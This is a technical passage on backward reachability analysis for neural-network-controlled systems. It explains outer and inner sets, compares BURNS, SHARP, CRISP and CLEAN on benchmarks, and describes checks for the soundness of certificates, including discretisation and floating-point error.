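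A rough calculation suggests why one pass was enough. Over the full range of x₁, the chord error of 0.18 calculated earlier for the cubic term changes the next x₂ by up to 0.053, half the width of the target. One step before the target, however, x₁ + 0.3x₂ must be at least 0.95, and x₂ is at most 3, so x₁ is at least 0.05. With nine chords over [0.05, 1.1], the error changes the next x₂ by at most 0.0034. Once the range of x₁ matches the outer set, another pass would remove almost nothing, and reducing the error further would take more breakpoints.

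The experiment does not measure how much a union of polytopes improves on a box when the plant is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues note that no other set-propagation method could handle this system. BReach-MILP accepts nonlinear plants, but they did not compare against it.

### The same oscillator with a tanh controller

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a tanh controller with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained to imitate the same policy. They enclosed each tanh with OVERT, as they had the cubic term in the plant. Each tanh had seven breakpoints and therefore six pieces, so this controller needs 60 binary variables per step, four times as many as the ReLU controller, although it has only ten neurons.

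The result is still an outer set, and it contained all the sampled states that reach the target. Relaxing both the plant and the controller now introduces error, which again stopped falling after the first refinement pass.

Part of the remaining error probably comes from the controller's graph, which the algorithm never rebuilds over a smaller region. If a neuron's input ranges from −3 to 3, six equal chords can be wrong by up to about 0.1. If the states that matter only produce inputs between −1 and 1, six equal chords over that range would reduce the maximum error by a factor of nine. Rebuilding the graph in each pass would be sound for the same reason as rebuilding the plant's enclosure. However, the graph's error cannot explain all of the remaining error, because the error also settled after one pass with the ReLU controller, whose graph is exact.

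### Tests with more state variables

Both oscillator tests have only two state variables. Zhang and colleagues had already tested a linear plant with four, a ground robot with two-dimensional position and velocity. Five steps required 95 binary variables, and solving the MILPs took 0.75 seconds, about as long as for the double integrator.

In March 2026, Zhang and Xu computed backward sets for a system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, which also has four state variables. They represented both the carts and their controller with recurrent networks of four and eight neurons, which carry internal memory from one step to the next.

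Their method first builds a hybrid zonotope of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state it leads to a given number of steps later. Intersecting this set with a target gives the backward set, so an analyst can change the target without analysing the networks again. In the example, some starting states led to the unsafe region, and following them forwards produced complete unsafe trajectories. Zhang and Xu recommend forward analysis for most safety proofs, because the starting region is usually much smaller than the operating region. They see backward sets as a way to find the dangerous starting states when a proof fails.

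The carts obey linear equations, and the network that replaces them is piecewise linear, so this test does not involve curved dynamics. For nonlinear plants, the larger backward tests use boxes, including the test on a six-state aircraft in the FABRIC paper by Akinwande and colleagues. No published test seems to use hybrid zonotopes on a nonlinear plant of that size. The smallest controller for the aircraft has 96 neurons, so with one binary variable per neuron per step, five steps would need 480 binary variables for the controller alone, plus any for the plant.

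## Computing sets that are guaranteed to reach a goal

Proving that a system reaches a goal requires an inner set. The solver can compute one with the relaxations from the earlier sections if it includes a state only when *all* the state's relaxed successors lie in the goal, rather than when *some* relaxed successor lies in the target, as it does for the outer set. The true successor is always one of the relaxed successors, so it must lie in the goal too.

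### Inner sets from a relaxed plant

Suppose [1.44, 1.96] in the scalar example is now a goal, and the bounds on x² are again one chord and one midpoint tangent over [0, 2]. For x above 1, the relaxed next state can be anything from 2x − 1 to 2x. Keeping this range in the goal would require x to be at least 1.22 and at most 0.98, which is impossible. For x up to 1, the range runs from x to x + 1, so x would have to be at least 1.44, which is also impossible. The inner set is therefore empty, although every state in [1.2, 1.4] reaches the goal.

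The range has a length of 1 and the goal is only 0.52 wide, so no other result was possible. A loose relaxation can leave no inner set even when the same bounds give a loose outer set that still excludes some states, as they did here with [0.44, 1.48].

Refinement solves the problem. The third pass for the outer set returned a box of about [1.188, 1.405]. Over this box, the bounds are

2.593x − 1.6810 ≤ v ≤ 2.593x − 1.6691.

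The lower bound is at least 1.44 for x ≥ 1.2036, and the upper bound is at most 1.96 for x ≤ 1.3995. Both ends are rounded inward, since rounding outward could add states that the bounds do not certify. The inner set [1.2036, 1.3995] covers 98 per cent of the true set. Most of the missing part is at the lower end, where the midpoint tangent is too low. A second tangent at x = 1.188 would move that end to 1.2001.

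Unlike an outer set, an inner set remains valid if the region leaves out some of the earlier states, but it cannot include any state outside that region. If the region is [1.3, 1.35], for example, the inner set is that same interval.

A MILP solver can find a successor that lies in the goal, but it cannot directly enforce that every successor does. It can search for a counterexample, which is a relaxed successor outside the goal. The states with a counterexample usually surround the inner set. In the scalar example, they lie on both sides of [1.2036, 1.3995]. Their smallest and largest coordinates therefore give no information about the inner set, and computing it requires a different kind of search.

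### BURNS: growing balls around sampled states

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) introduced the first algorithm for computing inner sets of nonlinear plants with neural controllers. The idea comes from the verification of image classifiers. Given a picture that the network labels as a cat, a verifier can calculate how far the pixels must change before the network could give a different label. The network then labels every picture closer than that as a cat. Similarly, BURNS calculates how far a starting state must move before the system could miss the goal, so every state closer than that is guaranteed to reach it.

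To go back t steps, the algorithm

1. draws states from a region and simulates the real loop until it finds a state c that is in the goal after t steps,
2. solves a MILP for the relaxed trajectory that misses the goal and starts nearest to c,
3. keeps the ball around c whose radius r is the distance to that starting point,
4. repeats this for several samples and takes the union of the balls.

The MILP in the second step minimises r subject to

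- x₀ is within r of c,
- each step from x₀ to x_t satisfies the relaxed plant and u = π(x),
- x_t is not in the interior of the goal.

If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the first condition is linear and each ball is a cube. For a goal with inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the last condition requires the largest aᵢ·x_t − bᵢ to be at least zero. The solver treats this maximum like the ones in the plant's bounds, with one binary variable for each side of the goal.

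In the scalar example, with the bounds over [1.188, 1.405] and the sample c = 1.295, the nearest relaxed misses are at about 1.2036, which is 0.0914 below c, and about 1.3996, which is 0.1046 above. The radius is therefore 0.0914, and the ball is about [1.2036, 1.3864]. A second sample at 1.31 covers the rest of the inner set. With the bounds over [0, 2], 1.295 itself can move to any point between 1.59 and 2.59 under the relaxation, so the nearest miss is at distance zero and the ball shrinks to a single point.

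### Why the balls are inner sets

Suppose some state at a distance less than r from c missed the goal in the real loop. Its true trajectory would satisfy every constraint in the MILP, because the relaxed plant includes all true transitions and the encoding of the ReLU network is exact. The trajectory would then be a solution with a distance smaller than r, which contradicts r being the minimum. Every state inside the ball therefore reaches the goal. States on the surface of the ball also reach it, because the loop is continuous and the goal includes its boundary.

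The argument holds only if the true trajectories stay where the relaxation is valid. Sidrane and Tumova choose this region from simulations and enlarge it if it does not contain the backward sets. If a trajectory left the region, the constraints might exclude it, and the solver could not report it as a miss. Outer-set computations exclude such trajectories by assumption when they restrict the state to the operating region, but for a proof of arrival it is safer to count leaving the region as a miss.

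If the solver runs out of time, the safe radius is again the dual bound, which here is a proven lower bound on the distance to any miss. The distance to the nearest miss found so far may be too large, because a closer miss may exist. In the scalar example with c = 1.295, the solver might first find the miss above c, at a distance of 0.1046. A ball of that radius extends down to 1.1904 and includes 1.195, which moves to about 1.428 and misses the goal. If the solver has proved that no miss is closer than 0.08, the ball [1.215, 1.375] is smaller than necessary, but every state in it reaches the goal. If the proven bound is still zero, the algorithm has certified nothing beyond the sample.

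### The numerical example

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a version of the ground robot from the earlier sections, with a constant speed and a network that sets only the heading. The network has three layers of 10 ReLU neurons. The goal is a rectangle two units wide and one unit high, and the analysis goes back seven steps. They used 5, 15 or 25 balls per step and sampled 10,000 random states per step to estimate how much of the true set the balls cover.

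| Balls per step | 1 step back | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | All steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 67% | 32% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 81% | 84% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

Coverage tends to fall as the analysis goes further back in time, which Sidrane and Tumova attribute to accumulated relaxation error. Computation time also rises steeply because BURNS is a symbolic method, and the seventh step alone took more than half of the total time. Sidrane and Tumova suggest hybrid analysis for longer horizons.

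To prove that a whole starting region reaches the goal, a further MILP searches the region for a state outside every ball. If no such state exists, every state in the region reaches the goal within seven steps, though not necessarily at the same step. With 25 balls per step in two dimensions, this MILP has 700 binary variables, but each check took less than 0.1 seconds.

The first of two candidate starting regions passed the check with 15 and 25 balls per step but failed with five. The second failed every time. An inner set may leave out states that do reach the goal, as happened for the first region with five balls, so the second region's failures do not prove that the robot misses the goal from there.

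### SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN

In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues proposed three methods that start from an outer set instead of a sampled state. Since the outer set contains every state that can reach the goal, the methods search inside it for a large box, then use forward analysis to check whether all states in the box reach the goal. The forward analysis overapproximates the set of states reachable from the box, so if the result lies inside the goal, the box is an inner set, regardless of how the method found it.

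**SHARP** shrinks the outer box towards its centre by multiplying the half-width in each coordinate by a separate factor between 0 and 1. It uses a line search based on golden-section search to look for the largest factors for which the box passes the forward check. In the scalar example, the refined outer box [1.1999, 1.4037] is centred at 1.3018. Shrinking it by 4 per cent gives about [1.204, 1.3996], which passes. The drawbacks are that the search may need many forward checks and that the inner box must have the same centre as the outer one.

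**CRISP** needs fewer forward checks. It spreads samples evenly over the outer set, tests each one, and computes the convex hull (the smallest convex set) of the samples that reach the goal. It then finds the largest box inside this hull, which can have a different centre from the outer set.

**CLEAN** finds the largest box in the outer set that contains none of the samples that miss the goal. The box must exclude each failed sample in at least one coordinate, and binary variables encode which one. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that grows with the number of failed samples and state variables.

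CRISP and CLEAN produce only candidates, because a state between two successful samples may still miss the goal. If the forward check rejects a candidate, the algorithm uses that candidate as the new outer set, takes new samples and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, it returns the empty set, which is valid but useless. To avoid wasting a forward check on a bad candidate, the algorithm can first sample the candidate and shrink it until no sample fails.

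In the scalar example with the operating region [−1, 2], the true set consists of [−0.6, −0.331] and [1.2, 1.4], and the smallest outer box is [−0.6, 1.4].

- The centre of the outer box is 0.4, which moves to 0.76 and misses the goal. SHARP therefore fails however far it shrinks the box.
- CRISP finds successful samples in both pieces. Their convex hull includes the gap between the pieces, so the forward check rejects the candidate, and repeating the procedure on nearly the same interval does not help.
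- CLEAN finds the longer piece, [−0.6, −0.331], give or take the spacing of the samples. A further round of sampling can trim the ends until the forward check succeeds.

Akinwande and colleagues consider such irregular sets uncommon in practice and include CLEAN for completeness.

In both CRISP and CLEAN, the "largest" box is the one with the largest sum of half-widths, which keeps the objective linear. This can favour long, thin boxes. In two dimensions, a box with half-widths of 1 and 0.01 has a larger sum than a box with half-widths of 0.5 and 0.5, but its area is 0.04 compared with 1. Maximising the product of the half-widths would avoid this but would make the optimisation problem harder.

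All three methods can go back several steps by using each inner set as the next goal. If one inner set leaves out a state, the next also leaves out the states that lead to it. In the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the largest upright square inside a tilted one is narrower by a factor of √2, so after eight steps the inner set is a sixteenth as wide as the goal. Checking a candidate over all the steps at once avoids this loss.

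### The comparison with BURNS

Akinwande and colleagues compared the methods on the three benchmarks they had used for outer sets. They went back five steps from the goals and encoded all five steps together. Each solver call was limited to 600 seconds and each forward check to 300 seconds. Each table cell shows the computation time and the volume of the inner set in millionths.

| System and neurons per layer | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
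|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 50 | 33 s, 635 | 7 s, 19 | 9 s, 382 | 7 s, 2.4 |
| TORA, 100 | 33 s, 635 | 7 s, 19 | 9 s, 382 | 7 s, 2.4 |
| TORA, 200 | 66 s, 470 | 11 s, 77 | 14 s, 384 | 10 s, 2.4 |
| Unicycle, 250 | 606 s, zero | 158 s, 5,880 | 137 s, 19,400 | 50 s, 16,700 |
| Unicycle, 500 | 1,524 s, zero | 126 s, 5,890 | 117 s, 34,300 | 36 s, 14,700 |
| Unicycle, 1,000 | 1,001 s, zero | 219 s, 5,850 | 191 s, 8,590 | 73 s, 16,100 |
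| Attitude, 32 | 558 s, zero | 18,041 s, 131 | 5,297 s, 686 | 13,828 s, 405 |
| Attitude, 64 | failed | 18,528 s, 131 | 5,724 s, 668 | 14,280 s, 447 |
| Attitude, 128 | failed | 17,834 s, 131 | 5,401 s, 683 | 13,455 s, 405 |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA, 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but took about four times as long. On the Unicycle it finished without certifying a set of nonzero volume, and on Attitude it also produced no usable set. CRISP succeeded on all nine problems. It gave the largest set on the five-step problems for both harder systems, except with the largest Unicycle controller, where CLEAN's set was almost twice as large.

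Even the best sets are small compared with the goal. CRISP's sets have 0.07 to 3.4 per cent of the goal's volume, though in four or six dimensions this corresponds to an average width 22 to 43 per cent of the goal's.

On Attitude, the difficulty for BURNS was finding a starting state, because it samples the whole six-dimensional operating region. A set as large as CRISP's fills less than one part in 800 million of that region, so the 50 million samples that fitted into memory would probably all miss it. The true set is at least as large as CRISP's and may be much larger, but it was evidently still hard to find by sampling. The newer methods sample only the outer set. BURNS could do the same without affecting its proof.

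The Unicycle failure is harder to explain, since BURNS did find starting states for that problem. Either the relaxed trajectories missed the goal even from the sampled states, or the solver ran out of time before proving a positive lower bound. The first would require tighter plant bounds, and the second more solver time.

The comparison may understate how well BURNS performs. Akinwande and colleagues implemented it themselves from the published description, so its performance depends partly on their choices. They gave it coarser plant bounds on Attitude because it otherwise ran out of time. They also report the best of ten attempts, which suggests they measured a single ball, whereas Sidrane and Tumova take the union of up to 25. A union could have increased the volume on TORA but not on the Unicycle, where every ball had zero volume.

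### Is a BURNS set certified?

Akinwande and colleagues describe their own sets as certified and those from BURNS as only assumed to be certified by construction. This is fair, because SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN check every set with a forward analysis before returning it, while BURNS relies on the proof that its method is sound.

The BURNS sets are still guaranteed to reach the goal if the relaxation is valid along the trajectories and the radius is a proven lower bound, since the argument above then covers every state in the ball. Akinwande and colleagues used proven bounds for all their reported results. A separate check can still catch mistakes in the code that computes the set, such as a radius taken from the wrong solver output. It is only partly independent, because in their experiments it relies on the same family of plant bounds and the same commercial solver. An analyst who wants both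 guarantees could run the forward check on each BURNS ball.

### Inner sets in a complete proof

The FABRIC strategy uses inner sets to shorten forward analysis. If the forward set after the first part of the horizon lies inside an inner set for the remaining steps, every starting state reaches the goal. Akinwande and colleagues used CRISP for this and compared the time taken with that of forward analysis alone.

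| System | Forward analysis alone | Forward analysis and CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

The combination was four to eight times faster on the Unicycle but 20 to 48 per cent slower on Attitude, where the same strategy had saved time in avoidance proofs. A single forward analysis can prove both arrival and avoidance, while FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. For both proofs together, FABRIC was still two to four times faster on the Unicycle but took about twice as long on Attitude.

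### Adding a correction to the controller

When a starting state lies outside the inner set, an engineer may be able to change the control input instead of looking for a better proof. The December 2025 paper on goal-reaching control by Zhang and colleagues considers loops of the form

x' = f(x) + B₁π(x) + B₂w,

where B₁ and B₂ are fixed matrices and w is a small correction to be chosen at each step. Its inner set contains states from which *some* sequence of corrections leads to the goal. In the scalar example, the state 1.19 moves to 1.4161 and misses the goal, but a correction of 0.03 would bring it in. Such a set says what the system can achieve with help, so it cannot certify the network on its own.

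The method first computes an outer set and puts a box around it. It then replaces f by its tangent at the centre of the box and bounds the error over the box. Finally, it shrinks the goal by this bound on every side and computes the backward set of the smaller goal for the linearised loop. This last computation is exact because the linearised plant is affine and the network is piecewise linear. Every state in the resulting set reaches the original goal in the real loop, because the error never exceeds the bound.

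In the scalar example without a correction, the tangent at the centre of [1.188, 1.405] is wrong by at most 0.0118 over that interval. The goal therefore shrinks to [1.4518, 1.9482], which gives an inner set of about [1.2082, 1.3995]. The chord-and-tangent method gave a slightly larger set because it uses the fact that the tangent to x² never lies above the curve, while this method allows for error in both directions.

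The result is a union of constrained zonotopes. To limit their number, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a well-spread selection. Discarding the rest keeps an inner approximation valid but can invalidate an outer one. Once the sets are known, finding the smallest correction that leads into the next set is a convex problem at each step.

They tested the method on a car with three state variables, a constant speed and a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons. Over three steps, all simulations from sampled states in the inner set reached the goal with the computed corrections. In a ten-step example, the car missed the goal without corrections and reached it with them. But the figures printed for that example cannot all be right, because the car starts 1.9 units from the goal along the horizontal axis and moves at most 0.1 units per step, so it could cover at most one unit in ten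 steps. The paper gives no volumes or running times, so it is unclear how the method compares with BURNS or CRISP.

Inner sets can also guide the design of the controller. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) starts with a planned trajectory and surrounds it with boxes that avoid the unsafe states and end inside the target. It linearises the plant along the trajectory, allows for the linearisation error, and computes a sequence of backward sets, which then guide the training of the network.

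## Checking a claimed certificate

A certificate of avoidance usually consists of a few outer sets and the claim that none of them touches the starting region. A reader can find many errors in such a claim without recomputing the sets.

| Check | What must hold | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Every possible earlier state lies in the operating region | The proof succeeds even for a controller that crashes |
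| Time steps | The sets cover every step of the horizon | A simulated run hits the obstacle at a step that nobody checked |
| Model | The equations allow for the real motion, including between steps | Simulations of the differential equation crash, while those of the discrete model do not |
| Solver | The sides of each box come from proven bounds, with an allowance for rounding | A state outside the set reaches the target |
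| Tightness | The sets are small enough to miss the starting region | The proof fails although no simulation does |
| Cost | Every proof needed finishes in the time available | The solver times out and the sets are very large |

### The operating region

A backward solver looks for earlier states only inside the operating region, so the outer set omits any dangerous state outside it. For example, in the Unicycle benchmark as printed in the appendix of the March 2026 FABRIC paper, the operating region limits the car's speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at a speed between 1.5 and 1.51. No outer set inside the operating region can therefore touch the starting region.

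A purely backward proof would therefore succeed for every controller, including one that drives straight at the obstacle. For example, a car that starts 0.45 to the right of the obstacle's centre and drives left at speed 1.5 moves 0.3 in one step and ends 0.15 from the centre, inside the obstacle. The solver cannot return this state because the speed is outside the region.

If one of the figures is a misprint, it is probably the one for the operating region. Two papers by Akinwande and colleagues, on OvertPoly (2025) and CLIPPER (September 2026), have the same starting speeds. Forward analysis does not need an operating region, and neither paper defines one, so they do not show what the region should have been. The obstacle in the FABRIC paper covers speeds from −2 to 2, which suggests that the region should be wider.

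The mismatch may affect the proof in the FABRIC paper less than a purely backward one. That proof uses forward sets for the first 47 steps and backward sets only for the last three, so the region has to contain the car's states at steps 47, 48 and 49, not its starting states. This is plausible, since the goal requires a speed between −0.5 and 0.5 and the car should have slowed down by then. An analyst could confirm it by checking that the region contains the forward set at step 47, with a margin for the most that the state can change in two more steps.

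For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues build the region into the model by clipping the state at its limits. Clipping uses only a maximum and a minimum, so a MILP can encode it exactly. It is legitimate if the vehicle has that limit in reality, such as a top speed that no input can exceed. If a car can travel at 1.5, clipping its speed at 1 would hide the fact that it can leave the region.

Some regions do not appear in the problem statement. In their January 2026 outline, Akinwande and colleagues define the system for all real states, but their plant bounds exist only over a finite grid, which then acts as the region. The ReLU encoding also limits the states, because it forces each neuron's input z to stay between l and u. In the scalar example, z = 1 − x, so if the software wrongly used l = −0.3, the solver would exclude every state above 1.3 and return [1.2, 1.3] instead of [1.2, 1.4],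 even with an exact plant.

An analyst can test for all these errors by running the verifier on a controller known to crash. If the verifier still certifies the system, some constraint is excluding the crash.

### Every step of the horizon

An outer set for t steps covers only collisions exactly t steps later. In the scalar example, the state 1.3 moves to 1.69, inside the target, and then to about 2.86, outside it. So 1.3 belongs to the one-step backprojection set but not to the two-step set, [1.0954, 1.1832]. A proof that used only the two-step set would wrongly certify 1.3 as safe.

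If the obstacle moves, each of its positions needs its own backward analysis. In a combined proof with five concrete backward steps, the last five time steps then take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 one-step calculations instead of five.

### The discretised model

The benchmark plants come from differential equations, but the proofs cover only the Euler approximation x' = x + δ·g(x, u). Sidrane and colleagues likewise state OVERT's soundness for discrete-time loops. Akinwande and colleagues warn that a tool's performance in continuous time does not necessarily carry over to the discretised system.

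How large is the Euler error for the Unicycle? Suppose that during each period of 0.2 seconds, the controller holds an acceleration a of at most 1 and a turn rate ω of at most 1 radian per second, and that the speed v stays below 1.5. The Euler formula gives the new speed and heading exactly, because their rates really are constant. The horizontal position has the second derivative

a·cos θ − v·ω·sin θ,

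which is at most √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80 in size. By the remainder formula for a Taylor expansion, the error in the position is at most

0.2² · 1.80 / 2 ≈ 0.036.

The same limit holds for the vertical position, and the real error can come close to it. For example, if the car points straight up and turns left at speed 1.5 without accelerating, the Euler formula predicts no horizontal motion, but the car moves 0.030 to the left.

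To make the proof cover the differential equation at the end of each period, an analyst can add the Euler error as a disturbance. The plants in the FABRIC paper have the form x' = x + (F(x) + u + e)·δ, which multiplies the disturbance e by the time step δ. An error of 0.036 in each position coordinate with a time step of 0.2 therefore requires a disturbance bound of 0.036/0.2 = 0.18. Entering 0.036 would make the bound five times too small. The benchmark's own disturbance affects only the speed, by up to 0.0001, and does not cover the Euler error.

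If the loop preserves distances in position, three backward steps extend the outer set by about 0.11 on each side, more than half the distance from the obstacle's centre to its edge. Dividing each period into ten shorter Euler steps reduces the error per period to 0.0036. The MILP then needs ten copies of the plant's bounds per period but only one copy of the network, since the input does not change within a period.

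The car can also hit the obstacle between two readings. Suppose it is at (0.22, 0.05), just to the right of the obstacle, and drives up and to the left at 45 degrees at speed 1.5. After one step it is at about (0.01, 0.26), just above the obstacle, but halfway through the step it is at about (0.11, 0.16), inside the obstacle. Since the car travels at most 0.3 per step, it is always within 0.15 of one of the two readings. Checking the readings against an obstacle enlarged by 0.15 on every side therefore catches any collision between them, but widens the square from 0.4 to 0.7.

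Continuous-time tools normally enclose the motion within a time step, but they may not do so in every comparison. To give all tools the same plant, Akinwande and colleagues replaced CROWN-Reach's integration with the Euler formula and removed the part that encloses this motion.

Computing a few steps by hand can also reveal a wrong model. The same paper lists a time step of 1 second for the first TORA problem, in which the cart's position must stay between −2 and 2. The cart starts at a position of at least 0.6 with a velocity of at most −0.6. Three Euler steps of 1 second move it below −2.1 whatever the controller does, because the controller affects the cart only through a term of at most 0.1. Yet five tools certified the property, so they presumably used a shorter step than the printed one. The FABRIC paper uses 0.1 seconds for TORA.

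### The solver and its arithmetic

When a solver stops early, only its proven bound gives a safe side for the box. In code written with JuMP, the optimisation library that OVERT's software uses, a reader can check the one line that reads the solver's result. `objective_bound` returns the proven bound, while `objective_value` returns the value of the best solution found so far. In the JuMP talk, Sidrane tells users to read `objective_bound`.

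The talk also recommends extending the time limit if the bound is not finite or if the relative gap between the bound and the best solution exceeds 0.50. A finite bound with a larger gap is still sound, so the gap threshold concerns precision. The relative gap can be misleading when the best solution's value is near zero, because solvers usually divide by the magnitude of that value. For example, a best value of 0.01 and a bound of 0.02 give a relative gap of 1.00, although they differ by only 0.01.

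A certificate needs the proven bound even when the solver's run ends normally, because the commercial solver Gurobi, by default, reports a solution as optimal once the relative gap falls below 0.01 per cent. By default, it also accepts constraints violated by up to 0.000001 and binary variables that differ from 0 or 1 by up to 0.00001. These tolerances mostly admit extra solutions, which makes an outer set larger, but rounding while the software builds or solves the problem can remove true solutions.

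*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrates that an adversary can systematically exploit such errors in some verifiers. It concludes that no complete verifier using floating-point arithmetic offered a guarantee at the time. The paper discusses three remedies:

- An exact MILP solver works with fractions instead of rounded decimals. Its answer holds only for a network that also runs exactly, and common deep learning libraries do not provide this.
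- A conservative solver rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The software that builds the MILP has to allow for rounding too.
- A quantised network uses such simple numbers that the verifier and the deployed controller can perform identical arithmetic.

An easier precaution is to require a gap between the outer sets and the starting region that is much larger than the solver's tolerances. This protects against small errors but doesn't prove the certificate is valid, because some networks can amplify those errors. In single precision, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. A network that performs this calculation could output 0 on the vehicle and 1 in the proof.

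Low precision makes the difference larger, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds for 16-bit numbers. For example, the Unicycle controller in the September 2026 paper subtracts 20 from the network's outputs to get its control inputs. Near 20, 16-bit numbers are 1/64 apart, so rounding the output alone can change the control input by 0.008, about 80 times the disturbance that the benchmark allows in the speed equation. With 32-bit numbers, this rounding error is about 0.000001.

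If an analyst can bound the total difference between the deployed network and the exact one, the disturbance e can include that bound. The bound doesn't need to be divided by the time step here, because e is added directly to u. The same allowance can cover errors from converting a network between file formats. Akinwande and colleagues checked one such conversion and found that the two versions agreed to within 0.0001.

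### What sampling can show

Sampling is a good way to detect an unsound outer set. The analyst simulates the loop from random states outside the set, and a single state that reaches the target disproves the claim. In the scalar example, replacing the plant by its tangent at x = 1 gives the unsound set [1.22, 1.48], which omits the dangerous states from 1.2 to 1.22. These states make up 1 per cent of the operating region, so 100 random samples from the region have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 500 samples have a chance of over 99 per cent. If the samples are taken only within 0.05 of the set's ends, 20 are enough for a chance of about 99 per cent.

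More state variables make gaps harder to find. If the missing part spans a tenth of the region's width in each of six coordinates, it fills a millionth of the volume, and 50,000 random samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of hitting it. Random samples could also miss the thin strip where the ground robot turns back towards its obstacle. Only the proof can establish that the set is sound, however many samples the set passes.

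The percentage of samples from the outer set that reach the target indicates how loose the set is. In the scalar example, BReach-MILP's set, [1.039, 1.48], is 0.441 long and the true set is 0.2 long, so about 45 per cent of samples should reach the target. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points. With several state variables, the percentage can be low even when the relaxations are tight. In the diagonal strip example, the true set filled only 19 per cent of the smallest box containing it. Comparing the outer box with a box around the successful samples gives a fairer measure of how much refinement could still remove.

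If an outer set overlaps the starting region, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the scalar system starts between 1.42 and 1.45. BReach-MILP's set contains this whole interval, although none of these states reaches the target. DRiPy's refined set, [1.1999, 1.4037], does not overlap the interval, so it proves safety.

If the set is sound, it contains every starting state that could reach the target at that step, so the analyst can still restrict simulations and further refinement to the overlap. A simulated collision proves that the system is unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues used sampling this way to cross-check which benchmark properties were false, with the same random samples for every tool.

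### The cost of a complete proof

FABRIC needs one backward analysis from the goal and another from the obstacle, because arrival requires an inner set and avoidance requires an outer set.

The table gives the FABRIC paper's running times in seconds. The last column adds the two proofs together.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Forward only | Combined, reach | Combined, avoid | Both combined proofs |
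|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 50 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 100 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 200 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 250 | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 1,000 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude | 6 | 3 × 32 | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
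| Attitude | 6 | 3 × 128 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

The largest Unicycle controller had the largest speed-up, more than seven times for each proof. The sums in the last column may be too pessimistic, because both proofs begin with the same forward steps. An analyst who saved those forward sets would need to compute them only once.

The gain on the Unicycle may not come entirely from the backward analysis. The combined method divided its 47 forward steps into four symbolic problems of ten steps and one of seven. If the forward analysis used five problems of ten steps, the shorter last problem could account for part of the difference, since symbolic problems become much harder with length. Running the forward analysis with its last ten steps split into problems of seven and three would show whether it does.

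The forward times come from OvertPoly, whose conference version is *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026). Newer forward tools are much faster. In the September 2026 tests, which used the same model of processor plus a consumer graphics card, CORA verified Unicycle with a 500-neuron controller in 13 seconds. CLIPPER verified 30 steps of Attitude, with a controller of three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, in 3.5 seconds. The controllers and some of the goals differ from those in the FABRIC paper, so the times are only roughly comparable, but an analyst with a similar problem should probably try one of these newer tools first.
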